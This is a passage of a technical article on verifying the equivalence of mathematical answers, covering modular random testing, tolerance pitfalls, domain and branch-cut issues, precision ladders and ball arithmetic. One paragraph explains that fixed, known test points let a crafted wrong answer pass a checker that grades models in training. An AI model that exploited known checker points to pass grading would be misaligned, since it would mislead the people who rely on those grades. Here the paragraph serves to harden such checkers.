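The lemma assumes exact arithmetic. Python's integers and fractions provide it, but the numbers can become very long. At a six-digit value of $x$, $x^{6000}$ has up to 36,000 digits. To avoid this, a checker can compute modulo a large prime $p$, which means keeping only the remainder after division by $p$ at every step. Addition, subtraction and multiplication work on remainders as usual. To divide by $a$, the checker multiplies by the inverse of $a$, the number whose product with $a$ leaves a remainder of 1. Because $p$ is prime, every remainder except 0 has an inverse.

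Working modulo $p = 101$, we can compare the reference $1/(x-1)$ with the candidate $(x+1)/(x^2-1)$ at $x = 7$. The reference is $1/6$, which equals 17 because $6 \times 17 = 102$ leaves remainder 1. The candidate is $8/48$. The inverse of 48 is 40, and $8 \times 40 = 320$ leaves remainder 17, so the two values match. The wrong answer $1/(x+1)$ gives 38.

The set $S$ now contains all $p$ remainders, so the limit is $d/p$. Cryptographers use primes as large as $2^{255}-19$, and *Spot checking polynomial identities* (2026) notes that one evaluation may then be convincing enough. A smaller prime such as $2^{61}-1$ fits in a machine word and is ample for checking answers. Comparing $(x-a)^{6000}$ with $(a-x)^{6000}$ was impractical when the algebra system had to multiply out both powers. Evaluating each power modulo $2^{61}-1$ takes 18 multiplications, and a wrong answer of the same degree passes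 with probability below $3 \times 10^{-15}$.

To compare quotients of polynomials, the checker discards any point where a denominator is zero and draws another. The difference of two quotients is itself a quotient, and it is zero exactly where its numerator is zero and its denominator isn't. If the numerator has degree $d$ and the denominator degree $e$, the limit becomes $d/(p-e)$, which is practically the same.

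Two different polynomials can also become identical modulo $p$ if $p$ divides every coefficient of their difference. For example, $101x$ equals 0 modulo 101. Few primes can cause this for any given pair of answers. A nonzero coefficient with 300 digits has at most 16 prime factors above $2^{61}$, so a checker that picks $p$ at random from a long list of such primes is very unlikely to pick one that divides it.

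Modular evaluation can't use a tolerance because numbers that are close together, such as $1/3$ and $0.333333$, can have unrelated remainders, so the method suits only exact answers. When a user working with the homework system LON-CAPA asked how to compare equations, Richard Fateman described both floating-point and modular evaluation in *Declarations* (2012), a Maxima mailing-list exchange. The first uses random floating-point values and accepts approximate agreement. The second, which he calls hash-coding, uses values from a finite field, such as the remainders modulo $p$.

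### Beyond polynomials

Gaston Gonnet extended random testing to wider classes of expressions in *Determining Equivalence of Expressions in Random Polynomial Time* (1984) and *New results for random determination of equivalence of expressions* (1986). He also wrote `testeq`, a command in the algebra system Maple that substitutes random numbers and computes modulo a prime. Monagan, in *Improving "testeq"*, gives an example that it handles correctly:

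$$e^{2x}\,x(x-1) - (e^x)^2(x^2-x) = 0.$$

Exponentials are difficult because exponents repeat with a different period from other numbers. Modulo 23, the numbers 1 and 24 are the same, but $2^1$ is 2 and $2^{24}$ is 4. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so each variable needs two values, one modulo 11 for use in exponents and one modulo 23 for use everywhere else.

In Monagan's example, let $x$ be 5 outside the exponents and 3 inside them, and let $e$ be 2. Then $e^x$ becomes $2^3 = 8$, and both $e^{2x}$ and $(e^x)^2$ become 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. The polynomial factors are both 20, so both products leave 15 and their difference is 0. If the first term had $e^{3x}$ instead, that term would leave 5, and the test would detect the error.

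*Mirage* (2024), a paper on finding faster versions of neural-network programs, proves a bound on the error of random testing in modular arithmetic. Equivalent programs always pass, and programs that differ by a sum of $k$ exponential terms pass a single test with probability at most about $1 - 1/k$. The test uses two primes, $p$ and $q$, where $q$ divides $p-1$. It allows at most one exponential on any path from input to output, which excludes $e^{e^x}$, because the first exponential produces a value modulo $p$ and a second would need one modulo $q$.

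For ten terms, that limit is about 90%, far weaker than $d/p$. Repeating the test lowers it, and around 130 tests bring it below one in a million. *Mirage* runs one test with $p = 227$ and $q = 113$, so that the numbers fit in 16 bits, and compares every element of the output. Its developers observed no false acceptances but planned a stricter check for the final program. An answer checker has only one formula to compare and little need for such small primes. With $p = 227$, the limit is 9% even for a polynomial difference of degree 20.

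Square roots cause a different problem. Modulo 23, the number 5 has no square root, while 2 has two, 5 and 18, and neither is "the positive one". If the program always takes the smaller root, then $\sqrt{2} = 5$, $\sqrt{3} = 7$ and $\sqrt{6} = 11$, but $5 \times 7 = 35$, which leaves a remainder of 12, not 11. The test would therefore treat $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{6}$ as different and lose its one-sided guarantee. Monagan lists square roots and trigonometric functions as limitations of `testeq` and proposes extensions based on number theory. A sine or cosine can be rewritten with complex exponentials, but this requires a number whose square is −1, which exists modulo an odd prime only if the prime is one more than a multiple of 4.

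### Why the limit fails for rounded values

Most answer checkers that use test points compute decimal values and accept a small difference. The limit $d/|S|$ does not apply to these checkers, because it covers only points where the difference is exactly zero. A tolerance also accepts points where the difference is small but not zero, and there can be far more of those.

Suppose the reference answer is 1 and the candidate is $1 + x^{20}$. Their difference, $x^{20}$, is zero only at $x = 0$, so an exact test at a random point almost always detects it. But $x^{20}$ is below $10^{-6}$ everywhere between 0 and 0.5, so a checker that draws its points from this interval and uses a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ always accepts the wrong answer, however many points it draws.

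Models are more likely to make mistakes such as replacing a function with the first terms of its power series. For every positive $x$ up to about 0.67, the polynomial $x - x^3/6 + x^5/120$ differs from $\sin x$ by less than 0.002%, the tolerance that ASyMOB uses. Five points drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 all fall in that range about 14% of the time.

According to Maxima's *numerical testing of identity* (2012), Maxima's own random test, `zeroequiv`, reports that $\sin(1/1000)$, which is about 0.001, equals zero. It also reports that $\sin(x + 1/1000) - \sin x$ equals zero.

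Large test points cause trouble when one term outgrows the others. Compare the reference $e^x$ with the wrong answer $e^x + x$ at a relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$. The relative difference is

$$\frac{x}{e^x + x},$$

which falls below $10^{-4}$ once $x$ exceeds about 11.7. If the checker draws $x$ uniformly from 0 to 100, each draw misses the extra term 88% of the time, and all five miss it with probability $0.883^5$, or about 54%. Four times as many draws reduce this to about 8%.

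The wrong answer $\tanh x$ differs from the reference 1 by less than $10^{-4}$ when $x$ is above about 4.95, so five draws from the same range all miss the error 78% of the time. A stricter tolerance can't fully fix this, because $\tanh x$ rounds to exactly 1 in binary64 when $x$ is above about 19.1. Even with zero tolerance, all five draws miss the error about 35% of the time.

A different range helps much more, as these probabilities of accepting the wrong answer after five draws show:

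| How the checker draws $x$ | $e^x + x$ for $e^x$ | $\tanh x$ for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from 0 to 100 | 54% | 78% |
| Uniformly from −100 to 100 | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Uniformly from 0 to 10 | about $10^{-25}$ | 3.3% |
| From 0.01 to 100, with equal shares for each power of ten | 0.07% | 0.4% |

No range is best for every formula. Small values expose the error in these examples but hide the error in $1 + x^{20}$.

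Some methods guarantee results from approximate values, but only for narrower problems. Chen and Kao test polynomials with integer coefficients at approximations of suitable irrational numbers, and their error probability falls as the approximations become more precise. Comparing values within a fixed tolerance doesn't have this property. Rounding can also make equal formulas give different values, so a disagreement proves that two formulas differ only if the checker knows how large the rounding error can be.

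### Formulas that agree on only part of their domain

Even with perfect precision, a test can miss differences outside the range it draws points from. The formulas $\sqrt{x^2}$ and $x$ agree for all positive $x$ and differ for all negative $x$, so a checker that draws only positive numbers always accepts one for the other.

In 2002, a message on the Maxima mailing list reported that Maxima's `zeroequiv` function treated $x - |x|$ as zero. The function tested only one point, the sine of a random number between 0 and 1, which is never negative. It also treated $x|x| - x^2$ as zero, though this too is nonzero for negative $x$. Smith (2002), in *Re: zeroequiv*, replied that he had expected the function to try several points and reject any where the expression blew up.

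Whether positive test points are enough depends on what the question assumes about its symbols. When Shalyt and colleagues add symbols to an ASyMOB problem, they can state in the prompt that the symbols are real and positive. Then $\sqrt{A^2}$ and $A$ are equal, and a checker that compared them at $A = -3$ would reject a correct answer.

The same question arises with complex numbers, where functions such as the square root and the logarithm have several possible values and software must pick one. The value it picks jumps across a line called a branch cut. For $x = 2$, both $\sqrt{x-1}\sqrt{x+1}$ and $\sqrt{x^2-1}$ equal $\sqrt{3}$. For $x = -2$, the first is $\sqrt{-3}\sqrt{-1} = -\sqrt{3}$ with the usual choice of roots, and the second is still $\sqrt{3}$. Complex arithmetic also allows formulas to be compared at some points where real arithmetic fails. At $x = -4$, $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$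 gives NaN in real arithmetic, but in complex arithmetic both it and Mathematica's exponential form equal $i$.

A formula may also be defined differently on different intervals. If a candidate is wrong on a fraction $f$ of the sampling range, the probability that $n$ draws all miss the error is $(1-f)^n$. For five draws, this is 59% when $f$ is 10% and 95% when $f$ is 1%. A checker needs 44 draws to reduce the probability to 1% when $f$ is 10%. Errors in a polynomial can't be confined to part of the range in this way, as lecture notes from UMass point out, but functions in general can be zero almost everywhere without being zero everywhere.

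Variables that stand for whole numbers need whole-number test points. The identity $\cos(n\pi) = (-1)^n$ holds for every whole number $n$, and a checker that substitutes $n = 1.37$ rejects it. On the other hand, small whole numbers are a meagre test. Join $n$ points on a circle with straight lines, no three of which meet at one point inside, and the number of regions is

$$1 + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{4}.$$

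The correct values for $n$ from 1 to 5 are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which suggest the wrong formula $2^{n-1}$. For $n = 6$ the correct value is 31, but the formula gives 32. A checker that draws $n$ from 1 to 5 always accepts the wrong formula, and one that makes five draws from 1 to 10 accepts it about 3% of the time.

A formula may have no value at some points, such as $(x-2)/(x-2)$ at $x = 2$. Smith observed that, strictly, an expression with no value at some point isn't equivalent to one that has a value there, but he suggested that a "slightly sloppy" version of the test might treat this quotient as 1. Most people marking homework would probably agree. If both formulas are undefined at a point, the checker should replace it with another, because the point provides no evidence about whether they are equal.

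A checker that discards undefined points may have none left. If the answer contains $\arcsin x$ and the checker draws only values above 1, every result is NaN in real arithmetic. Python's `all` function returns true for an empty list, so a program that skips undefined points and then tests whether the rest agree will accept any answer. The checker should require a minimum number of usable points and return "undecided" if it can't find enough.

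Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, tested an online handbook of formulas maintained by the US standards institute NIST. They translated its equations for Maple and Mathematica and tried to simplify the difference between the two sides to zero. When that failed, they evaluated the difference numerically at ten fixed points. Four of the points are complex numbers at distance 1 from zero, and six are real. None is 0, ±1 or ±$i$, where singularities are common. An equation passes the numerical test only if its two sides differ by less than 0.001 at every point that its known conditions permit.

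Of 3,474 equations that Mathematica couldn't simplify, 784 passed the numerical test and 1,784 failed. Most of the others timed out or caused errors. Greiner-Petter and colleagues blame the failures mainly on missing conditions and branch cuts, which led them to evaluate equations at invalid points, so a failure doesn't mean that the handbook is wrong.

They also ran the numerical test on 1,235 equations that Mathematica had already confirmed by algebra. The test rejected 94 (7.6%), though each passed at some of its points. In 79 cases Mathematica returned infinity or an indeterminate value, and most of the others involved conditions that appeared only in the surrounding text. This is good evidence that domain faults alone can cause a noticeable share of false rejections. The rate for ordinary exam answers may well be lower, since formulas in a handbook of special functions have more singularities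 than most.

### Antiderivatives and their constants

ASyMOB's rule for indefinite integrals, that the difference must be the same at all five points, is sensible, but it has several weaknesses.

The first is its scale. If the candidate has the same constant as the reference, the true difference is 0 and the computed differences are rounding noise, such as $4 \times 10^{-16}$ at one point and $-9 \times 10^{-16}$ at another. These differ greatly in relative terms, so the checker has to judge the variation against the size of the answers, not the size of the differences. But if the answers are very large, the resulting tolerance can hide a real error. For example, a candidate with an extra $\ln x$ can pass when both answers contain $e^x$ and all the points are large.

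The parameters cause another problem. Shalyt and colleagues describe a test that draws new values for every variable each time, including the parameters. Both $\ln x$ and $\ln(Ax)$ are correct integrals of $1/x$ for positive $x$ and $A$. Their difference, $\ln A$, doesn't depend on $x$ but changes whenever the checker draws a new $A$, so the numerical rule, followed literally, rejects a correct answer. The checker can avoid this by keeping the parameters fixed while $x$ varies, then repeating the test with another set of parameters.

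Finally, the constant can change from one interval to the next. For $\arctan x$ and $-\arctan(1/x)$ it changes only at 0, but some antiderivatives jump again and again. One textbook method for integrating $1/(2+\cos x)$ gives

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{3}}\arctan\left(\frac{\tan(x/2)}{\sqrt{3}}\right),$$

which jumps by about 3.63 at $x = \pi$ and again every $2\pi$ after that. Another form has no jumps:

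$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{3}} - \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}}\arctan\left(\frac{\sin x}{2+\sqrt{3}+\cos x}\right).$$

The two forms are equal between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. If a checker draws five points from 0 to 100, the points almost never all lie between the same two jumps, so the checker rejects one form when the other is the reference.

Differentiating both answers removes the constants, including those that differ between intervals. The checker can then compare the two derivatives, or compare the candidate's derivative with the function in the question, which also guards against an error in the reference answer. Differentiating a formula is mechanical, unlike integrating it. However, the test no longer detects jumps, which can matter. The integral of $1/(1+x^2)$ from −1 to 1 is $\pi/2$, but someone who uses the antiderivative $-\arctan(1/x)$ and ignores its jump at 0 gets $-\pi/2$, which is impossible because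 the function is positive. A question's author has to decide whether to accept an answer that is correct only on separate intervals.

### Choosing better points

In their study of language models that rewrite formulas, Nguyen and colleagues combine several sources of test points:

| Source | Points | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed special values | 0, ±1, ±π, ±infinity, very small and very large numbers | Cancellation, roots and periodic behaviour |
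| Random values | Equal shares from five ranges: near zero, around one, moderate, large and large positive | Terms that matter only at some sizes |
| Boundary values | The threshold of each condition in a piecewise formula, and points just on either side | Changed or misplaced conditions |

Equal shares matter because almost all numbers drawn uniformly from a wide range are large. Between 0 and 100, for instance, 90% of draws are above 10. The boundary values address the problem of small fractions $f$ because they test a piecewise formula where it is most likely to be wrong.

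Special values such as 0 and 1 are useful for finding differences between formulas, but agreement there is poor evidence of equality because many wrong answers also match the correct one at those points. For example, $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ are equal at both 0 and 1. Greiner-Petter and colleagues avoid such points, while Nguyen and colleagues include them and treat undefined results separately. If only one of two formulas has a value at a point, their test records a change of domain. It accepts a rewrite that is defined at more points than the original and rejects one that is defined at fewer.

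Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the domain in about 1% of its rewrites that passed the structural check, while GPT-4o mini and Phi4 did so in 21% to 27% of theirs. An answer checker could use the same rule, accepting $x+2$ for the reference $(x^2-4)/(x-2)$, but it would need to allow for questions in which the domain is part of the answer.

Complex points can reveal errors that real ones hide. For example, testing at $x = i$ distinguishes $\tanh x$, which is about $1.56i$ there, from 1. But complex points are suitable only if the formulas are meant to hold for complex numbers. For real $x$, $\sqrt{x^2}$ and $|x|$ are equal, but at $x = i$ they are $i$ and 1.

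The points also need to be new for each comparison. The lemma assumes that the polynomials are fixed before the checker draws its points. If the points $x_1, \dots, x_5$ are known in advance, adding $(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_5)$ to the right answer produces a wrong one that passes every test. Reusing the same points is reasonable for checking a handbook whose authors never saw them, but less so for training, where the same checker grades a model's answers millions of times. A checker can draw new points each time and still be reproducible if it records the random seed, the number that determines the program's draws.

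Testing at random points doesn't help with constants such as $e^{1/4}$, which have no variables to replace. Only a more accurate evaluation with a known error bound can add evidence about them.

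## More digits, guaranteed error bounds and proofs of equality

The simplest way to evaluate a constant more accurately is to carry more digits. Arbitrary-precision arithmetic lets the user choose how many. SymPy uses mpmath for this, a Python library whose numbers have the same form as binary64 numbers, except that the significand and exponent can grow until memory runs out. The user sets the precision in bits or decimal digits. One decimal digit takes about 3.32 bits, so 50 digits is about 170 bits, and 256 bits is about 77 digits. mpmath can also evaluate ASyMOB's answer $e^{838310/4}$, which overflows in binary64.

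### What a chosen number of digits guarantees

Setting mpmath to 50 digits doesn't guarantee 50 correct digits in the result. According to mpmath's *Precision and representation issues*, the library correctly rounds each addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root of real numbers. Its exponentials, sines and logarithms should be accurate to the last bit, but the error analysis behind them may be heuristic. For a whole formula, the only guarantee is that mpmath works with at least the chosen precision. Cancellation can still destroy digits, so the user may need to calculate with many more digits than the answer requires.

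SymPy's `evalf` method, which adds digits by itself when terms cancel, comes closer to such a guarantee. An example in SymPy's *Numerical evaluation* applies it to a near miss that a model might well write. The $n$th Fibonacci number is

$$F_n = \frac{\varphi^n - (-1/\varphi)^n}{\sqrt{5}}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{1+\sqrt{5}}{2}.$$

The second power shrinks quickly, and dropping it gives the wrong formula $\varphi^n/\sqrt{5}$. For $n = 100$, the correct value is about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$, and the wrong formula differs from it by $5.6 \times 10^{-22}$. `evalf` computes this difference correctly with its default settings.

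For $n = 1000$, the two values are about $4.3 \times 10^{208}$ and differ by $4.6 \times 10^{-210}$. Subtracting them cancels more digits than the default limit of around 100 can handle, so `evalf` returns `0.e+85`, which has no correct digits. Raising the limit to 500 digits gives the correct difference.

By default, `evalf` returns such a result without an error message, but with `strict=True` it raises an error. The option `chop=True` replaces very small results with an exact 0. The documentation suggests it for users who already know that the terms cancel completely, which is what a checker has to determine.

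In *What is Sympy's interface promise for evalf?* (Hartman, 2022), a user asked SymPy's developers how far these digits can be trusted. Oscar Benjamin replied that the error bounds are usually good but heuristic in places, so they may fail in obscure cases. He would prefer to rework nearly all of `evalf` with ball arithmetic, an approach that its original author, Fredrik Johansson, had since used in a separate library.

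Many programs simply fix a generous precision. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, took values computed with 256 bits as the truth when they measured rounding errors. Whether that is enough depends on the formula. The relative gap between $F_n$ and $\varphi^n/\sqrt{5}$ is about $\varphi^{-2n}$, or $10^{-0.418n}$, so for every fixed precision there is an $n$ beyond which the two agree in all the digits:

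| Precision | Decimal digits | Wrong formula looks right from about |
|---|---|---|
| binary64 | 16 | $n = 38$ |
| 50 digits | 50 | $n = 120$ |
| 256 bits | 77 | $n = 184$ |
| 1,000 digits | 1,000 | $n = 2{,}400$ |

A fixed precision can also hide the errors it is meant to reveal. At $x = 10^{-40}$, $1 - \cos x$ is about $5 \times 10^{-81}$, so small that $\cos x$ rounds to 1 in 256 bits. The formula $(1-\cos x)/x^2$ therefore evaluates to 0 in both binary64 and the 256-bit reference calculation, and comparing the two shows no error, although the true value is 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues' sampling gives very small numbers a proportional share of the samples when a variable has no stated range, so points like this could occur in their data.

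mpmath's documentation suggests repeating a calculation at a higher precision to see whether the results agree, and describes this as "quite (but not always!) reliable". It fails for $\tanh 10000$, which differs from 1 by less than $10^{-8685}$. A calculation with 50 digits and another with 500 both give exactly 1.

### A near miss that binary64 cannot see

The constant

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

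falls short of the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by about $7.5 \times 10^{-13}$. The relative gap is about $3 \times 10^{-30}$. Binary64 numbers of this size are 32 apart, so the format can't hold the whole number itself. Rounding errors in the exponent do more damage, because they can move the computed power by up to about 2,000. Any relative tolerance wide enough to allow for that error accepts the whole number as the value of the power.

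Carrying more digits helps only if there are enough of them. In an example from mpmath's *Contexts*, calculating $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ with 25 digits gives 262537412640768744.0000001. This wrongly puts the power above the whole number 262537412640768744, and nothing in the output shows the mistake. The error in the exponent is below $10^{-24}$, but the exponential multiplies it by $2.6 \times 10^{17}$. With 50 digits, the result is correct.

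If the checker gives SymPy the difference between the two answers as one expression, `evalf` raises the precision until the difference has correct digits and returns $-7.5 \times 10^{-13}$. `math_equal` instead evaluates the answers separately and converts both to binary64, which discards the extra digits.

### Ball arithmetic

Ball arithmetic attaches a guaranteed error bound to every number. A ball $[m \pm r]$ stands for all numbers from $m - r$ to $m + r$, and every operation returns a ball that contains all possible results. *Arb* (Johansson, 2016) describes a C library built on this idea. Arb is now part of FLINT, a library for number theory, and Python programs can use it through the python-flint package.

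Addition adds the radii:

$$[a \pm r] + [b \pm s] = [a+b \;\pm\; (r+s+\varepsilon)].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a bound on the error from rounding the new midpoint. For multiplication, suppose the true values are $a+x$ and $b+y$, where $|x| \le r$ and $|y| \le s$. Their product differs from $ab$ by $ay + bx + xy$, so

$$[a \pm r] \times [b \pm s] = [ab \;\pm\; (|a|s + |b|r + rs + \varepsilon)].$$

For a function such as sine or the exponential, the program evaluates the function at the midpoint and bounds how much it can change within the ball. For example, the exponential of any number in $[m \pm r]$ differs from $e^m$ by at most $e^m(e^r - 1)$, plus rounding error.

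These rules are enough to evaluate $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ with 53 bits, the precision of binary64, if each rounding error is at most half a unit in the last place:

| Step | Midpoint, approximately | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi$ | 3.14 | $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| $\sqrt{163}$ | 12.77 | $8.9 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| $\pi\sqrt{163}$ | 40.11 | $9.2 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{17}$ | 2,400 |

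Subtracting the whole number leaves a ball that still has a radius of about 2,400 and contains 0. It allows the two answers to be equal, and it also allows them to differ by thousands. With 128 bits, every rounding error is smaller by a factor of $2^{75}$, and the difference becomes

$$[-7.4992740 \times 10^{-13} \;\pm\; 6 \times 10^{-20}].$$

This ball lies entirely below 0, so the power and the whole number are different. The same estimate gives a radius of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ for 30 digits, nearly three times the gap. This is consistent with mpmath's own example, in which its interval arithmetic, a related method, is inconclusive with 15 or 30 digits but gives the correct answer with 60.

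A ball can be much wider than necessary. If $x$ is $[1 \pm 0.1]$, then $x - x$ gives $[0 \pm 0.2]$, because subtraction treats the two copies of $x$ as unrelated. *Computing hypergeometric functions rigorously* (2016) gives the example of $[0 \pm 10^{123}]$, a correct but useless ball for π. Raising the precision usually shrinks such balls to a useful size, so badly written formulas need extra digits but don't lead to wrong verdicts. For $(1-\cos x)/x^2$ at exactly $x = 10^{-8}$, 53-bit ball arithmetic returns a wide ball around 0 that includes the correct value, 0.5, whereas binary64 returns 0.

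Guaranteed error bounds add little computing time because only the midpoint needs full precision, and 30 bits are enough for the radius. Johansson compared Arb with MPFR, a standard arbitrary-precision library without error bounds. With 128 bits, Arb took 1.03 times as long as MPFR for an addition, 1.09 times for a multiplication and 1.79 times for a division. It computed powers about nine times faster because it uses a better algorithm. A library that stores both endpoints at full precision took about twice as long as MPFR for most operations. Binary64 arithmetic runs directly on the processor and is much faster than any of these libraries.

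### The precision ladder

A checker can now choose its precision automatically:

1. Write the candidate answer minus the reference answer as one exact expression, $D$.
2. Set the precision to 64 bits.
3. Compute a ball that contains $D$.
4. If the ball excludes 0, return "different".
5. Otherwise, double the precision and go back to step 3, unless the precision has reached its limit. In that case, return "undecided".

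Doubling the precision after each failed attempt limits the time spent on failures. If each attempt takes at least twice as long as the one before, all the failed attempts together take no longer than the final, successful one. Johansson finds doubling close to optimal in general, and *Nemo/Hecke* (2017), which describes two algebra packages for the programming language Julia, also recommends restarting with twice the precision.

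Most wrong answers can be rejected at the first precision, 64 bits. The wrong subset count of 16,384 differs from $2^{14}-1$ by 1, and WolframAlpha's false match differs from the true constant in the tenth digit. The pair with $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ needs the second precision, 128 bits. Johansson gives a harder case, $\sin(\pi + e^{-10000})$, whose true value is about $-1.1 \times 10^{-4343}$. The balls contain 0 at every precision from 64 to 8,192 bits and exclude it only at the ninth, 16,384 bits. A checker limited to 4,096 bits, or about 1,230 digits, would return "undecided" when comparing this number with 0.

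The verdict "different" is sound because the ball contains the true value of $D$. If the ball excludes 0, then $D$ isn't 0, however much precision the calculation lost. This assumes that the library has no bugs, but even established libraries have them. While testing Arb, Johansson found that version 3.1.3 of MPFR returned wrong results for some square roots and values of the Riemann zeta function, at ordinary inputs and precisions. MPFR's developers fixed the errors quickly.

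It also depends on the program receiving exactly the numbers in the answers. If a checker stores a model's answer 0.1 in binary64 before passing it to an interval or ball library, the library gets a number slightly above one tenth, with a radius of 0. The ladder will then wrongly find that the answer differs from $1/10$, because the stored number does. mpmath's documentation warns about this and recommends passing the text `'0.1'` instead.

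For rounded or measured answers, the ladder can use a tolerance $t$. The checker accepts the answer if the whole ball for $D$ lies between $-t$ and $t$, rejects it if the whole ball lies outside that range, and computes more digits if the ball straddles an edge. A true difference of exactly $t$ would keep the loop running up to its limit. This happens when comparing 0.3333 with $1/3$ at `math_equal`'s tolerance, but exact fraction arithmetic settles this case immediately.

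### Why the ladder cannot confirm equality

If the two answers are equal, $D$ is 0 and every ball for $D$ contains 0, so the ladder correctly never returns "different". It doesn't normally return "equal" either. In the 2022 exchange with Hartman, Aaron Meurer, another SymPy developer, gave the example $\sin^2 1 + \cos^2 1 - 1$. `evalf` tries up to about 124 digits and stops without finding a correct digit. Even with a million digits, it would find only that the result is extremely small.

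An exception occurs when the arithmetic is exact in binary, as it can be for whole numbers and for fractions whose denominators are powers of two. The radius is then 0, and the ball $[0 \pm 0]$ proves equality, as it does for $\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{4}-\frac{1}{2}$. But $\frac{1}{3}$ has no finite binary form, so $\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{3}-1$ never gets a radius of 0.

No program can decide equality for all numbers that programs can approximate. For any computer program, we can define a number that is $2^{-n}$ if the program stops after $n$ steps and 0 if it runs forever. Running the program for $k$ steps is enough to find this number to within $2^{-k}$. A method that could always determine whether such a number is 0 could also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. *Calcium* (Johansson, 2020), a paper on a library for exact real and complex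 numbers, concludes that equality of numbers that programs can approximate is only semi-decidable. If two of them differ, a program can find a proof that they do, but no program can find a proof of equality in every case where they are equal.

Proving equality therefore takes some knowledge about where the numbers came from.

### Gaps around zero

The easiest case is when $D$ must be a whole number. If its ball lies strictly between −1 and 1, then $D$ is 0, because no other whole number fits. Johansson uses the same reasoning to count partitions, the ways of writing $n$ as a sum of positive whole numbers. The count is the sum of an infinite series of exponential-like terms, and if the ball for that sum contains only one whole number, that number is the count. Without such bounds, the last digit is easy to get wrong, and past versions of Maple returned wrong counts for several values of $n$,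 including 11,269.

If two fractions $a/b$ and $c/d$ are different, they differ by at least $1/|bd|$, because their difference is a nonzero integer divided by $bd$. Showing that they differ by less than $1/|bd|$ therefore proves that they are equal.

The same idea works for algebraic numbers, the roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Every number built from whole numbers with arithmetic and roots is algebraic. Suppose that $w$ is not 0 and that

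$$c_0 + c_1 w + c_2 w^2 + \cdots + c_n w^n = 0,$$

where the coefficients are whole numbers and $c_0 \ne 0$. (If the constant term were 0, we could divide the equation by $w$ until it wasn't.) If $|w| \le 1$, no power of $w$ is larger in size than $w$ itself, so

$$|c_0| = |c_1 w + \cdots + c_n w^n| \le |w|\,\bigl(|c_1| + \cdots + |c_n|\bigr).$$

Therefore

$$|w| \ge \min\left(1,\; \frac{|c_0|}{|c_1| + \cdots + |c_n|}\right).$$

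This limit depends only on the polynomial's coefficients, so a program that has the polynomial can work out the precision needed to decide whether $w$ is 0.

For example, $w = \sqrt{10^{16}+1} - 10^8$, which binary64 computes as 0, satisfies

$$w^2 + 2 \times 10^8\,w - 1 = 0.$$

If $w$ isn't 0, it is at least $1/(2 \times 10^8 + 1)$, or about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. With 64 bits, the error is below $10^{-11}$, so one evaluation is enough to determine whether $w$ is 0, and it shows that $w$ is not.

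### Cardano's cube roots

Cardano's equation

$$\sqrt[3]{\sqrt{108}+10}-\sqrt[3]{\sqrt{108}-10} = 2$$

is one that STACK's equivalence test can't establish. Call the cube roots $a$ and $b$, and let $v = a - b$. The difference of their cubes is $a^3 - b^3 = 20$, and their product is

$$ab = \sqrt[3]{108 - 100} = 2.$$

Expanding $(a-b)^3$ gives

$$v^3 = a^3 - b^3 - 3ab(a-b) = 20 - 6v.$$

To compare $v$ with 2, substitute $v = w + 2$ and collect the terms:

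$$w^3 + 6w^2 + 18w = w\,(w^2 + 6w + 18) = 0.$$

So $w$ is either 0 or one of the roots of $w^2 + 6w + 18$, which are $-3 \pm 3i$. Both roots have absolute value $\sqrt{18}$, about 4.24, so any calculation that shows $|w| < 4$ proves that $w = 0$ and that Cardano's equation is exactly true.

Bounding $a$ and $b$ to one decimal place is enough. The cube of 2.7 is 19.68 and the cube of 2.8 is 21.95, so $a$, the cube root of 20.39, lies between 2.7 and 2.8. Similarly, $b$ lies between 0.7 and 0.8. Then $v$ is between 1.9 and 2.1, and $|w|$ is at most 0.1. A numerical test with a tolerance would also accept the answer, but proving equality requires the polynomial.

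(Here $w$ is real and the other roots aren't, so algebra alone would also have been enough. In general, some of the other roots may be real, and the numerical bound is needed to exclude them.)

A related method identifies each number by a polynomial that has it as a root and by its approximate position. According to its documentation, STACK's test currently treats the sets $\{-\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{3}\}$ and $\{-2/\sqrt{6}\}$ as different. Both numbers satisfy $3x^2 - 2 = 0$, whose roots are about 0.816 and −0.816. Both numbers are negative, so both are the second root. Johansson's library Calcium represents each algebraic number by the simplest polynomial that has it as a root and a small region that contains the number but no other root of that polynomial. Two algebraic numbers are equal exactly when they have the same polynomial and are the same root of it, so the library can always decide whether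 two of them are equal, given enough time and memory.

The computation can become slow because the degree of the polynomial grows quickly. The sum $x = \sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3}+\sqrt{5}+\sqrt{7}+\sqrt{11}+\sqrt{13}+\sqrt{17}$ is a root of a polynomial of degree 128. In Johansson's test, SageMath, which combines everything into one such polynomial when a comparison needs it, took 2,200 seconds to confirm that $x - (x-1) - 1 = 0$. Calcium took 0.003 seconds because it keeps the seven square roots as separate symbols, which cancel without any large polynomial. A checker should therefore try quick algebra before it computes a gap.

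### Logarithms and exponentials

Numbers that involve π, exponentials or logarithms usually aren't algebraic, so there may be no polynomial from which to calculate the gap. Calcium instead looks for relations between the parts of the expression. At each precision, it first checks whether the relations it already has reduce $D$ to 0. If they don't, it evaluates $D$ as a ball and returns False (the answers are different) if the ball excludes 0. If the ball contains 0, it searches for new relations, tries to prove them and goes on to a higher precision. It returns Unknown when it reaches a limit, such as 4,096 bits.

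The search relies on the digits, but the proof doesn't. Consider

$$\frac{\log(\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3})}{\log(5+2\sqrt{6})} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

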